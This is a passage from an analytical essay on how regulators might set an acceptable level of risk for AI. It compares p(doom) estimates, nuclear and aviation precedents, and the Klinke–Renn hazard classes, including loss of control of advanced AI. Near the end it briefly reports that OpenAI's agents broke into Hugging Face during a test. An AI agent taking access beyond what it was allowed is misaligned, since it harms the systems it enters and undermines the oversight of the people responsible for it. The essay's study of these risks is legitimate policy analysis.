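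There is far less data for checking estimates of rarer harms. Murray and colleagues observe that the lack of biological attacks in recent years puts an upper bound on their frequency. But 30 years without an attack would show, with 95% confidence, only that attacks happen less than about once a decade, and a new AI model could change the rate. Loss of control over an AI system has no comparable history.

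Jackson and colleagues held a workshop with 22 experts, who pointed out that risk models cover only some of the possible scenarios, so many of them may give only a lower bound on the risk. A lower bound is good enough for deciding which defence to fund first, but a regulator needs an upper bound to confirm that a company is within a limit.

### What companies measure instead

AI companies mostly test capabilities. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) argues that a capability score is one input to a risk estimate and can't replace it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the safety policies of 12 companies against practices from older industries. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance. The scores partly measure how closely the companies follow SaferAI's own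 recommendations, but the policies are public, so anyone can check that the risk limits are missing.

Many companies also report only the risk that a model adds to a baseline. Ziosi and colleagues found companies using several baselines, including human performance, the company's previous model and its competitors' models. European transport regulators also set a relative rule, but it requires a new system to be at least as safe as the best existing ones. A rule that lets each model be slightly more dangerous than the last doesn't limit the total risk. If every release may add 20% to the risk, ten releases can multiply it by about six without any company breaking the rule.

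### What a p(doom) figure is

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. Figures like this are known as p(doom), a person's stated probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* gives a range of them, including 99.99% from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. The AI pioneer Yann LeCun considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton has said 10–20%, but he told CNN that anyone who gives such an estimate is "really just making a wild guess".

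Estimates differ partly because people are answering different questions. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) contrasts nine forecasters who gave a 30.5% chance that AI kills most of humanity by 2200 with a larger group who gave a 0.38% chance of extinction by 2100. The first figure is 80 times the second. Spread evenly over the years, the risks are about one in 500 and one in 20,000 a year, which halves the gap before accounting for the different outcomes. Writers also sometimes misstate a forecast's dates when they repeat it. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, changes Hubinger's time frame from a decade to a deadline of 2030, which would more than double the yearly risk his forecast implies.

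But researchers still disagree when they all answer the same question. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* cites a survey of researchers from December 2024 in which the median estimate for the chance of extinction or extreme disempowerment was 10%. A quarter said 1% or less, and another quarter said 25% or more.

A p(doom) is a personal judgement, not the output of a tested model. Shendruk calls it a hunch with a percent sign and adds that averaging many hunches doesn't turn them into data. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, worries that when a safety researcher says 10%, people take it as an expert estimate, although no field has a record of predicting such an event. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, asks what the hazard is, what is exposed to it and how vulnerable that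 is. In many extinction stories the direct hazard is an engineered virus, and AI researchers have no special knowledge of how dangerous one could be.

Personal judgements can still be informative. After the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA's managers had estimated the chance of losing a shuttle at about one in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers had estimated about one in 100. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, which is close to the engineers' estimate. Confirming that estimate took many flights and 14 deaths, and nobody can run a similar series of trials with extinction.

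The gap between estimates matters less if the borrowed tolerance is strict. Even a 0.38% risk by 2100, averaged over the years, is about 50 times the one-in-a-million yearly level below which British nuclear inspectors generally don't pursue a risk further, and about 5,000 times Stuart Russell's limit of one in 100 million. The dispute is therefore mainly about whether such estimates deserve any weight.

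A regulator also needs to know how a decision would change the risk. Forecasters may give a low p(doom) because they expect governments to step in, so a low estimate doesn't show that intervention is unnecessary. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI forecasters now match the best humans on ordinary questions, but that about a year earlier they did much worse on conditional ones, such as how a policy would affect crime.

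### What to do when the estimates are weak

One response is to demand a wider margin. Stelling and colleagues say that thresholds should include safety margins because dangerous abilities could appear unexpectedly, and Jackson and colleagues suggest that enforcing a limit may require conservative assumptions. The best argument for a wider margin is that uncertainty raises the average risk. Suppose an assessor's middle estimate is one in a million, with a 5% chance that the true risk is at least ten times higher. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the average is 2.7 times the middle estimate. If there is instead a 5% chance that the risk is at least 100 times higher, the average is 50 times the middle estimate. But setting the margin requires knowing how wrong the estimate could be, which Rasmussen's team misjudged.

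Others would regulate capabilities, procedures or containment instead of using a number. AI companies do this in practice, as do aviation regulators for software. An inspector can check whether a company has protected its model from theft, but can't observe a risk of one in a million. An accurate forecast may also leave out something important. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) retells the story of a mainframe manufacturer that carefully forecast world demand for computing power without considering that people might get it from laptops.

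Touzet and colleagues support part of this approach. They looked at five industries, including nuclear power and finance, and found that all combine probabilities with firm guarantees against unacceptable events. They want the same for AI but admit that developers can't give such guarantees for current models, whose inner workings emerge from training rather than from a design engineers understand.

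The remaining response is to give weak estimates little weight and wait for evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor make the best case for discounting them. In a 2026 introduction to their earlier essay, Normal Tech's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, they say that p(doom) makes vague fears look more precise than they are. They argue that if they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, nobody would act without seeing their evidence. They don't object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises a large panel of AI forecasters. They also want governments to strengthen defences against attacks rather than wait. Few of September's critics recommend simply waiting, and Benthall says he is "all for AI regulation".

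The case for discounting high estimates applies equally to low ones, because no tested model supports a p(doom) of zero either. Jackson and colleagues also see a problem with waiting for a validated model, since only a catastrophe could fully validate a model meant to help prevent one. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* takes a more moderate position, dismissing the probabilities but not the warnings.

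The mathematician Timothy Gowers doesn't fit any of these camps. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), he says he is far too uncertain to argue for a particular view of the risk. But he joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety, because the stakes are high and he wants more people to think about them. He notes that cutting the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save more than eight million lives on average. He treats his uncertainty as a reason to do research, which is compatible with any of the three policies.

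The choice should depend on the harm. Waiting for data is reasonable for online fraud, where more data becomes available each year, but makes little sense for a harm that nobody could recover from. A margin wouldn't help much with that kind of harm either, because nobody has a sound enough estimate to add it to. Regulators would have to rely mainly on containment and procedure.

### What early reactors and aircraft had to meet

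AI's risk estimates are crude, as nuclear power's were in the 1950s, but that similarity doesn't justify giving AI the same patience. Poor estimates reflect limited knowledge of a hazard, and almost every new technology starts with them. They don't show how bad an accident could be or whether anyone could contain it.

Early reactors had no numerical limit on risk, but they had to meet strict rules on distance. An American rule of thumb from 1950 called for an empty zone around each reactor, with a radius in miles of one-hundredth of the square root of its heat output in kilowatts. For a large modern plant producing 3,000 megawatts of heat, the radius would be 17 miles. Electricity companies wanted to build closer to their customers, so regulators let them replace most of the distance with a containment building.

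Nuclear safety rules in effect loosened as plants grew. During the 1960s, American companies went from running plants of about 200 megawatts to ordering ones five times as large, with little experience of anything in between. By 1967, government advisers recognised that the molten core of such a plant might break through its containment. Safety then depended on emergency cooling, whose reliability nobody had yet calculated. AI developers also scale up quickly, and they have more reason to avoid repeating this part of nuclear history than any other.

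Britain's Windscale reactor had no containment building when it caught fire in 1957 and spread radioactive material across the country. The physicist John Cockcroft had insisted on adding filters to its chimneys late in construction, and he didn't need the probability of an accident to justify them. Colleagues had mocked the filters as Cockcroft's Follies, but they caught much of the radioactive dust.

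Safety standards in early aviation were far more lenient. More than 30 of the US Post Office's airmail pilots died between 1918 and 1927. The US government began licensing pilots and inspecting aircraft in 1926 but set no maximum accident rate. The pilots had chosen the job, a crash seldom killed more than a few people, and investigators could learn from the wreckage.

This history supports some leniency towards AI failures that are similarly small and instructive, provided the people at risk have agreed to it. Such leniency can also do harm, since pilots died of faults that later engineers knew how to prevent. For larger harms, the nuclear precedent is stricter than it first appears, because regulators assumed that the accident would happen and required protection against it.

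### What would count as maturity

Forecasters could start by predicting harms that happen often enough to check their predictions. Harford describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project involving the psychologist Philip Tetlock. In it, AI forecasters estimate the chance of losses from AI ranging from a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to a tenth of the world's population. They put the chance of the largest loss below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. Waiting to see whether that loss happens isn't a sensible way to test the forecasts, but the smaller losses can be used to test them. If the forecasters correctly give each of 50 separate losses a 20% chance, about ten should happen.

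A good score on forecasts of smaller losses would justify only limited trust in forecasts of larger ones. A billion-pound fraud and the loss of control over an AI system have different causes, so skill at predicting one may not carry over to the other.

Agreement between independent teams would be further evidence. Jackson and colleagues recommend building several models on different assumptions, because similar results would raise confidence and differences would show which assumptions matter. The teams would need their own experts and data, since two teams that asked the same language model could agree only because they shared its mistakes. Estimates can vary widely even in established industries. In a European project that ended in 2002, seven teams assessed the same ammonia plant, and their estimates of how often some accidents would happen differed by orders of magnitude.

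Researchers can also test parts of a risk model before any disaster occurs. Some developers already run trials that measure how much an AI system helps novice hackers complete a task. A team could publish its prediction before such a trial and compare it with the result. If several teams predicted these results well over successive generations of AI models, regulators would have a reason to trust their estimates for that step of an attack.

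## Schemes that classify hazards by several features at once

People can often tell that a hazard's harm would spread worldwide, or appear only after decades, before they can estimate how likely it is. Some risk researchers therefore score each hazard on many features and use the whole profile to decide how to regulate it. This helps them avoid choosing a comparison because of a single similarity. Airliner crashes and climate change can both kill many people, but a crash is over in minutes, so regulations that suit one would not work for the other.

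### Twelve scales for 93 hazards

In *The nature of technological hazard* (1983), Hohenemser, Kates and Slovic scored 93 hazards, from skateboards to nuclear war, on twelve scales. Most of the scales were logarithmic, so one step up meant roughly ten times as many deaths, or ten times as long a delay. They then used factor analysis, a statistical method that finds which scores tend to rise and fall together, to reduce the scales to five factors.

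| Scale | What it measures | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Intentionality | How far designers mean the technology to harm living things | Biocidal |
| Potential nonhuman mortality | The most harm it could do to other species | Biocidal |
| Experienced nonhuman mortality | The harm it has already done to them | Biocidal |
| Persistence | How long a release stays dangerous | Delay |
| Delay | Time between exposure and harm | Delay |
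| Transgenerational effects | How many future generations are at risk | Delay |
| Recurrence | Average time between significant releases | Catastrophic |
| Maximum human mortality | The most people one event could credibly kill | Catastrophic |
| Annual human mortality | Average deaths per year in the United States | Mortality |
| Population at risk | Number of Americans exposed | Global |
| Concentration | Strength of the release compared with the natural background | Global (in reverse, since hazards that reach everyone tend to be dilute) |
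| Spatial extent | How far from its source one event does significant harm | No clear factor |

A hazard counted as extreme if it scored near the top on at least one factor, which gave five classes of extreme hazard. Kates, in *Managing Technological Hazards*, illustrates the five factors with pesticides, which are designed to kill; asbestos, which stays potent and causes harm after a delay; jumbo jets, which can kill hundreds at once; motor vehicles, which kill people all the time; and acid rain, which might do damage on a global scale. A sixth class, for hazards extreme on several factors, included nuclear war, pesticides and recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms. The seventh class was for ordinary hazards, such as aspirin and skateboards.

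Hohenemser and colleagues offered the profile as an orderly way to set priorities. In pilot tests, lay people understood it, and it seemed to capture much of what worried them about a hazard. But it doesn't provide a risk tolerance. A regulator could use it to decide that pesticides deserve attention before skateboards, but would still have to decide how many deaths from pesticides to allow.

The scheme is also awkward to apply to AI. Hohenemser and colleagues treated every hazard as a release of energy or material, but bad advice from a chatbot has no concentration to compare with a natural background. They also didn't include a scale for how uncertain the other scores are, which matters because a new technology's class can depend heavily on an untested worst case. In 1983, recombinant DNA shared a class with nuclear war, largely because of what it might do, but laboratories now use it routinely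 to make insulin. Containment rules may have contributed to its good record, so the high scores weren't necessarily unreasonable.

Kates separates how hazardous a technology is from how likely it is to surprise people. Motor vehicles are extremely hazardous, but they kill people in familiar ways. He looks to the sociologist Charles Perrow's work for an account of surprise. Perrow describes complex systems whose parts are so tightly coupled that one failure starts a process nobody can stop. AI could score modestly on past deaths and still be very surprising in this sense.

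### Klinke and Renn's six classes

The German Advisory Council on Global Change, a panel of scientists that advises the German government, proposed a scheme in 1998 that gives uncertainty a much larger role. Klinke and Renn (2002), in *A New Approach to Risk Evaluation and Management*, developed it further. They use nine criteria:

1. extent of damage
2. probability of occurrence
3. uncertainty about the damage and the probability
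4. ubiquity, or how widely the damage spreads
5. persistence, or how long the damage lasts
6. reversibility, or whether people can restore what was there before
7. delay between the trigger and the harm
8. inequity between those who benefit and those who bear the risk
9. potential to mobilise the public, through protest or political conflict

Risks with modest scores on every feature need only routine management. Klinke and Renn sort the rest into six classes named after figures from Greek myth, such as Damocles, who had to sit under a sword hung by a single hair, and Cyclops, whose one eye represents seeing only one side of a risk.

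| Class | Defining profile | Example | Strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sword of Damocles | Very large damage, low and fairly well-known probability | Nuclear plants, large dams | Risk-based: shrink the worst case and prepare for emergencies |
| Cyclops | Large damage that experts can estimate, unknown probability | Earthquakes | Risk-based: study the probability and prepare for surprises |
| Pythia | Unknown damage and unknown probability | The early spread of BSE, or mad cow disease | Precautionary: limit exposure while research continues |
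| Pandora's box | Widespread, persistent and irreversible effects, often with unclear damage | Long-lived pollutants | Precautionary: restrict the source and find substitutes |
| Cassandra | High probability and large damage, but a long delay | Climate change | Discursive: build public support for acting early |
| Medusa | Low probability and small damage, but strong public fear | Electromagnetic fields | Discursive: involve the public and build trust |

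The three strategies address different difficulties. Under a risk-based strategy, regulators compare estimates of probability and damage, as they do for a reactor. When those estimates are missing, regulators use a precautionary strategy and keep the hazard small enough to contain or reverse. When the main obstacle is disagreement or indifference, a discursive strategy calls for public deliberation. A hazard can change class as people learn about it. For example, a Pythia hazard would become a Cyclops if research put a firm upper limit on the damage it could cause.

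Some hazards fit more than one strategy. FoodNavigator's *Managing risk, the best approach for Europe?* (2003) describes a simpler version by Renn, which gives genetically modified crops ("green biotechnology") as an example of a hazard that calls for precaution, and genetic engineering in general as an example of one that calls for public discourse. A regulator of modified maize could reasonably choose either strategy.

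### Three AI hazards

Anthropic borrowed its safety levels from biology, but neither of these schemes seems to have an established application to AI. The second is easy enough to try, as in the table below. The scores are illustrative and based on rough judgement, not measurement.

| Criterion | Faulty advice from a chatbot (illustrative) | Help with a biological weapon (illustrative) | Loss of control of an advanced system (illustrative) |
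|---|---|---|---|
| Damage | Usually small | Up to hundreds of millions of deaths or more | From minor to extinction |
| Probability | High | Unknown | Unknown |
| Uncertainty | Low to medium | High for probability, lower for damage | High for both |
| Ubiquity | High | High if the agent is contagious | Possibly global |
| Persistence | Low | Medium | Possibly permanent |
| Reversibility | Mostly high | Low for victims, higher for society | Possibly none |
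| Delay | Short | Months or years of preparation | Unknown |
| Inequity | Low for users | High | High |
| Mobilisation | Medium | High | High |

Faulty advice mostly needs routine management. Mistakes are common, so a company can count them, correct the model and compensate people for their losses. The total harm can still be serious. If 100 million people a year asked a chatbot about their health and its advice killed one in 10 million of them, ten people would die every year. Yet each user's risk would be below the level at which British nuclear inspectors usually stop pressing for improvements. The damage score therefore depends on whether we measure the risk to each user or the total harm per year.

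Help with a biological weapon fits the Cyclops class best. Epidemiologists can estimate the damage from a pandemic, as Lipsitch and Inglesby did for flu, but nobody knows how likely an attack is. The German council put nuclear, biological and chemical weapons in this class. Klinke and Renn's strategy would mean studying how much models help attackers and preparing vaccines, stockpiles and hospitals in case an attack happens. But if an attacker could design an agent far worse than anything in nature, there would be no known limit on the damage, and Pythia would fit better.

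Loss of control over AI fits the Pythia class, since neither its probability nor its damage is known. It also partly fits the Pandora's box class, because a system that spread widely might be impossible to remove. Both classes call for precaution, so the choice between them matters little in practice. A regulator would limit what such systems can reach, test them in small steps and avoid relying on a numerical estimate of the risk.

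The scheme cannot classify AI as a whole, because AI's damage ranges from a spoiled recipe to human extinction. Averaging the three columns would give a moderately harmful, moderately reversible hazard that resembles none of them. Raman and colleagues likewise recommend thresholds for separate categories, including weapons, cyberattacks, deception and discrimination. They point out that these categories overlap, since an attacker could use a highly autonomous model for a cyberattack.

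Splitting AI into separate hazards could hide harms that build up across many uses. Klinke and Renn (2006), in *Systemic Risks as Challenge for Policy Making in Risk Governance*, apply their scheme to risks whose effects spread far beyond where the harm begins. A flaw in a model that hundreds of products share would be one such risk. A regulator could score it as a fourth hazard without going back to a single score for AI.

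### Existing classifications of AI

The European Union's AI Act has the best-known risk tiers for AI. The first tier bans certain practices, such as social scoring and, with exceptions, systems that infer workers' emotions. The second, "high-risk", covers listed uses such as sorting job applications and judging creditworthiness, along with safety components in regulated products. The third requires that people be told when they are talking to a chatbot or looking at a deepfake. The Act leaves most other uses unregulated. It classifies systems mainly by their use, and has separate rules for general-purpose models.

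The EU AI Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, but Koessler and colleagues note that it doesn't use these to define the boundaries between its categories. A program that ranks job applicants is high-risk, whatever its error rate, because the Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use. The developer must then reduce the remaining risk until it is "judged to be acceptable", but the Act sets no numerical threshold for acceptable risk.

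When the European Commission wants to add a use to the AI Act's high-risk list, it must consider several factors, including how severe the harm could be, how many people it could affect, whether they can realistically opt out, whether they are in a weak position, and how easily someone could reverse the outcome. These factors overlap heavily with Klinke and Renn's criteria. The Act assigns them no weights, so two officials could consider all of them and reach opposite conclusions.

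The Act treats one of the three AI hazards differently from the other two. An ordinary chatbot that gives bad advice is subject only to transparency duties, unless someone builds it for a listed use such as triaging emergency patients. Biological weapons and loss of control both come under the rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk, and the accompanying code of practice lists both as risks to assess. Klinke and Renn's scheme separates these two because experts can estimate the damage from a pandemic much better than the damage from losing control of a system nobody has built.

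RAND (2024), an American research organisation, describes AI alongside asteroids, abrupt climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes. For each hazard, it covers the likelihood and consequences where it can estimate them, the causes and uncertainties, and whether the risk is likely to change within ten years. The shared headings make the hazards easier to compare, but AI has only one entry. The pandemics entry includes engineered pandemics, so an attack planned with an AI model could come under either entry.

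Psychologists have also asked the public to rate AI, in the tradition of Slovic and Fischhoff's studies. In a German survey published in 2024, Philipp Brauner and colleagues had 1,100 people rate 71 statements about what AI might do, on subjects including medical care, art and warfare. Participants rated how likely, risky and beneficial each was, and how desirable it was overall. Perceived benefit predicted overall desirability somewhat better than perceived risk did. A regulator can learn something from this survey about the potential to mobilise the public, but very little about the other eight criteria.

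### Weights, cut-offs and missing numbers

Suppose a regulator scores two hazards from 1 to 9 on each of two features. AI-assisted fraud gets 9 for probability and 3 for damage, while loss of control gets 2 and 9. With equal weights, fraud ranks first by 12 points to 11. If damage counts double, loss of control ranks first by 20 to 15. Only the weights changed, and no measurement could show which weights are right.

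If each step on the probability and damage scales stands for a factor of ten, adding the two scores is equivalent to multiplying probability by damage, so equal weights rank hazards by expected loss. Doubling the weight on damage is equivalent to multiplying probability by damage squared, which is the Dutch rule for nuclear accidents. We can't use similar arithmetic to work out how much damage one step of irreversibility is equivalent to.

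Klinke and Renn avoid this problem by not adding up the scores. They assign a class according to which criteria stand out, but someone still has to decide how much damage counts as "large" and which criteria to include. *Precautionary principle and discursive strategies* (Klinke and Renn, 2001) used eight criteria and left out inequity, which in effect gave it no weight. *Hazards with escalation potential* (International Science Council, 2023) lists ten features of hazards that could grow into global catastrophes, including the erosion of trust and the ability to bypass emergency services. Neither of these two is a separate criterion among Klinke and Renn's nine.

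A new hazard is hard to score for the same reason that its risk is hard to estimate. Klinke and Renn's scheme partly addresses this by treating "unknown" as an informative score that leads to precaution. But "unknown" covers very different states of knowledge. Biologists know far more about how an engineered virus might spread than anyone knows about how an advanced AI system might escape control, yet the probability is unknown in both cases.

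Even if everyone agreed on AI's class, that wouldn't settle its risk tolerance. The Damocles class contains reactors and dams, whose regulators set different limits, and also meteorites, for which no regulator can set a limit. If AI were classed as a Cyclops, a regulator might compare it with earthquakes. American building standards aim for at most a 1% chance that an earthquake will make a building collapse within 50 years, or about one in 5,000 a year. But that figure applies to a single building and would be far too lenient for a pandemic. If AI were classed as a Pythia, there may be no number to borrow, because that class is for hazards whose probability and damage nobody can estimate. Looking for a comparison for loss of control in this way leads to a set of hazards that regulators control by restricting exposure.

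Defenders of the schemes can accept most of this and still say that explicit scores at least show where people disagree. Klinke and Renn intended something similar, since they wanted to combine expert analysis with public deliberation. Evan Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance of loss of control within a decade would put that hazard close to the Cassandra class, as a likely disaster that people are slow to act on. Someone who thinks the danger is practically zero and the fear is the real problem would choose Medusa. Both might agree on how irreversible and widespread the damage would be if the disaster happened, so they could focus on finding evidence about its probability.

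Classifying hazards this way works only if the scores have fixed meanings. Two people who both rate a probability as "high" may mean 2% and 40%, so it makes sense to copy the numerical steps that Hohenemser and colleagues used.

Scoring a hazard can also show that people disagree about how to respond to it rather than about its profile. Narayanan and Kapoor call loss of control speculative, which is close to how Klinke and Renn describe a Pythia. People who want to restrict frontier models often stress the same uncertainty. The two sides could fill in much of the scorecard alike and still disagree about whether ignorance justifies restricting a technology, and so about the strategy that Klinke and Renn attach to the Pythia class.

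## How each side chooses its comparisons

People who argue about AI in public usually compare it with one or two familiar hazards, and few of them score hazards on nine criteria. They tend to choose hazards for which society's risk tolerance suits their conclusion.

People who want strict limits cite tightly regulated machines and medicines. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a post that accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives and drew more than 110 million views. Axios explained the alarm that followed by noting that almost nobody would tolerate a 10% risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. People who want looser limits cite widespread technologies that turned out well, as Narayanan and Kapoor do with electricity and the internet. Others list AI with dangers that people already live with, such as asteroids, pandemics and nuclear war.

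AI companies draw their comparisons from several fields. Anthropic modelled its safety levels on those of biology laboratories. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who leads Google's AI work, proposed a system of self-regulation based on parts of the financial industry, according to the Los Angeles Times. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic ramp up AI warnings as competition heats up* reports that OpenAI compared AI to electricity and cars, arguing that society can make AI safe, as it made cars safe with seat belts, speed limits and driving licences. Since 2023 OpenAI has also called for an international authority like the one that inspects nuclear sites. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an essay in the Breakthrough Journal compared the failed test to a prototype flight.

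The pattern has exceptions. Bostrom is best known for warning about extinction but compares AI with surgery. Narayanan and Kapoor choose nuclear power as the model for accidents with AI products. Homeland Security Newswire uses the atomic bomb project to demand more evidence from people who warn about AI. Nobody seems to have counted how often each side uses each comparison, so the examples show a tendency but not its strength.

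### Risks that people are used to

James Hammitt told Broad and Metz in September 2026 that we tolerate familiar risks and fear new ones. He gave the example of flying, which people think is more dangerous than driving because they drive more often, even though flying is safer.

Someone who wants looser limits could take this to mean that fear of AI is exaggerated and will fade. But it could equally mean that people have grown too tolerant of cars. Fear of flying may even have helped make flying safe by giving airlines and governments a reason to prevent crashes.

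A large risk can also look small when it comes from a familiar hazard. Broad and Metz write that scientists consider the threat of a pandemic that wipes out most of humanity "low, if not zero". They then cite the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the chance of an existential catastrophe from a pandemic at one in 30 over a century. That is about one in 3,000 a year, more than 300 times the level at which British nuclear inspectors usually stop pressing for improvements. Broad and Metz don't mention that Ord, in the same book, put the risk from AI at one in ten.

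### Ways to tilt a comparison

Quoting a regulator's target can make an industry look safer than it has been. Behrens and Özcan give the American limit for core damage, one in 10,000 per reactor-year, but the world's reactors have melted down about once every 4,000 reactor-years. Some of those reactors were never subject to the American limit. Most countries kept their reactors running after the accidents, which is hard to square with the claim that society tolerates only one in 10,000. Defenders of that claim can reasonably answer that a standard describes what people demand, and that regulators tightened their rules in response to the accidents. Still, the record shows how far an industry with strict targets can miss them.

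Changing the unit of exposure can also bias a comparison. Most people would take the one-in-ten chance in the Boeing example from Axios as the risk of the flight they are about to board, but Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% for AI covers a decade. Someone who flies 20 times a year takes 200 flights in a decade, and a 10% risk spread evenly over them is about one in 1,900 per flight. That is 190 times smaller than one in ten, though still high enough to ground any airline.

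Advocates can also choose only well-run industries. The four that Behrens and Özcan compared with AI (nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation) all have mature regulation, so they are weak evidence of what societies usually tolerate. The introduction to their report also mentions dams, which are a less flattering example. The American government introduced safety rules for its own dams only in 1978, after several had failed, including the Teton Dam in 1976. Kierans and colleagues chose a more mixed group of four case studies, which includes cybersecurity, where breaches are common. People who cite only electricity and the internet are similarly selective, because asbestos also spread through much of the economy. Builders, shipyards and carmakers all used it for decades while it was killing people.

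Some people borrow a number without the institutions that make it work. Campos and colleagues took the figure of one in a billion from aviation, where it depends on accident investigators and the single-failure rule. Khlaaf and West accuse AI companies of comparing AI's dangers to those of the early nuclear age while discarding the risk limits that engineers developed then. David Victor, by contrast, borrows the nuclear industry's peer review without any number. He says openly that he wants only one of regulation's two functions, so nobody should be misled. Borrowing part of a regime is misleading when listeners assume that the rest came with it. They might assume this about Anthropic's safety levels, which were borrowed from biology without the outside review that biologists face.

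A comparison is also unfair if it compares AI's worst case with another technology's average. The 10% in Axios is the chance of AI's worst outcome, but people mostly judge a drug by its usual side effects, not by disasters like thalidomide, which injured more than 10,000 babies around 1960. Comparing worst cases instead changes little, because no drug's worst case is close to human extinction. The opposite mistake is to consider only ordinary accidents. Seat belts and speed limits reduce crashes that kill a few people at a time. OpenAI's comparison with cars therefore doesn't cover the dangers for which OpenAI wants an international body that could slow AI development.

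### What research on analogies has found

Matthijs Maas lists 55 ways of describing AI, including "stochastic parrot" and "the new electricity", in the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*. He argues that such descriptions influence what engineers invent, what researchers study, which problems reach politicians, which solutions they consider and how courts apply the law. For example, American law protects websites from liability for what their users post. The company behind a chatbot may get some of that protection if a court treats the chatbot as a search engine, but probably won't if the court treats it as a source of new content. Dozens of papers on AI metaphors had appeared by 2025, according to Making Science Public (2025).

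A risk tolerance borrowed from another hazard depends on factual claims that can be false, such as the assumption that people could recover from the first disaster and learn from it. Maas thinks an analogy can't be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose. That may be true of a phrase like "stochastic parrot", but not of a comparison used to set a risk tolerance.

Comparisons change people's opinions, but usually not by much. Maas describes a 2011 study in which people who read about crime as a "beast" were more likely to recommend law-and-order policies than people who read about it as a "virus", though most people in both groups did. Blair, Lendway and Schwartz (2024), in *Learning From Yesterday, Today*, ran three experiments with 4,444 Americans, describing foreign policy decisions and varying whether the president justified them with a historical parallel. On average, a parallel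 raised agreement that the president had chosen the best strategy by 7.4 percentage points. Historical parallels worked better than appeals to gut feeling but no better than other reasoned justifications, such as expert advice. Earlier studies had mostly found weak effects or none.

None of these experiments was about how much risk to accept. A researcher could test whether the comparison affects that by giving everyone the same odds of an AI disaster, comparing AI with a nuclear reactor for one group and with cars for another, and asking both groups how much risk the government should allow.

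Political scientists also disagree about whether leaders use analogies to reach decisions or to justify them afterwards. In *Analogies at War*, Khong (1992) used declassified documents and interviews with senior officials to argue that three analogies could account for the American decisions of 1965 to fight in Vietnam: the Korean War, the 1938 Munich agreement with Hitler, and the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu in 1954. Private documents are better evidence than speeches because officials have less need to win support for a war in private, although they also try to persuade one another. Gavan Duffy objected that Khong overemphasised individual choices and neglected the structures that constrained them. If Duffy is right, those structures might have led to war whichever analogies the officials had in mind.

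Mumford (2015) argues in *Parallels, prescience and the past* that since 2001 politicians have increasingly chosen analogies to justify policies on ideological grounds. Supporters of the Iraq war compared Saddam Hussein to Hitler, and opponents compared the war to Vietnam. But one of his examples suggests that analogies can also guide decisions. The day after the 11 September attacks, President Bush complained that his advisers were all thinking of the Gulf War, when he had Vietnam in mind. Members of his administration then drew different lessons from Vietnam. Colin Powell worried about fighting without a strategic plan, while Donald Rumsfeld wanted to avoid pauses in the bombing. Similarly, Stuart Russell and Victor both compare AI with nuclear power, but Russell takes a numerical limit from it and Victor takes peer review.

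AI forecasters have a similar dispute. The online guide *Inside/outside view* describes an experiment in which students who pictured their Christmas shopping in detail expected to finish more than a week before Christmas. A control group expected to finish four days before, and both groups finished three days before. The economist Robin Hanson argued from such results that people should predict the future by looking at similar past cases instead of imagining how events will unfold. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, replied that this leads to "reference class tennis", in which each side insists on its own class of past cases.

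Yudkowsky has a point, because one Christmas shopping trip is much like another, while AI differs greatly from reactors and electricity. But people can use the phrase to dismiss any comparison without examining it. *Multitudinous outside views* says we have no clear way to judge which class is right. We can still reject a class that someone chose for the result it gives.

### The evidence about motives

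In September 2026 the Associated Press asked, in *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety*, what AI companies gain by warning about their own products. Experts and former government evaluators said the companies, which were about to offer shares to the public, seemed to want public favour and safety rules on their own terms. Anthropic replied that it had called for regulation for several years, and OpenAI pointed out that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models. Daily Sabah reports that David Sacks, a former adviser to President Trump, accuses Anthropic of wanting regulation to sideline its competitors. It also quotes Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI hype, as saying the companies' talk of a slowdown sounded like "pre-IPO marketing".

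These accusations rely heavily on what the companies stand to gain, which is weak evidence of why they say something. Critics can accuse a company of wanting to avoid regulation if it compares AI to electricity, or of wanting to shut out rivals if it compares AI to nuclear power. Since a selfish motive could explain either choice, it doesn't help us decide which comparison is better.

People can also choose a bad comparison out of habit, without meaning to mislead anyone. Blair and colleagues cite the historian Ernest May, who found that policymakers tend to use the first analogy that comes to mind without testing whether it fits. Zack Korman, who founded an AI security company, told Broad and Metz that too many people who think about AI risk interpret every event through a story they have told for more than a decade.

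A comparison can be right even if it benefits whoever makes it. A company that sells fire alarms profits from telling a hotel owner that the hotel has the same wiring as another that burned down, but the owner can check the wiring to see if this is true.

### Four rules for both sides

Maas suggests asking which features an analogy brings out, which it hides and what other analogies someone could have used. People who borrow a risk tolerance could follow four stricter rules:

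1. List the features that matter before looking at the tolerance.
2. Say what evidence would make you drop the comparison.
3. Accept the whole regime, including its costs.
4. Use at least one comparison that cuts against your view.

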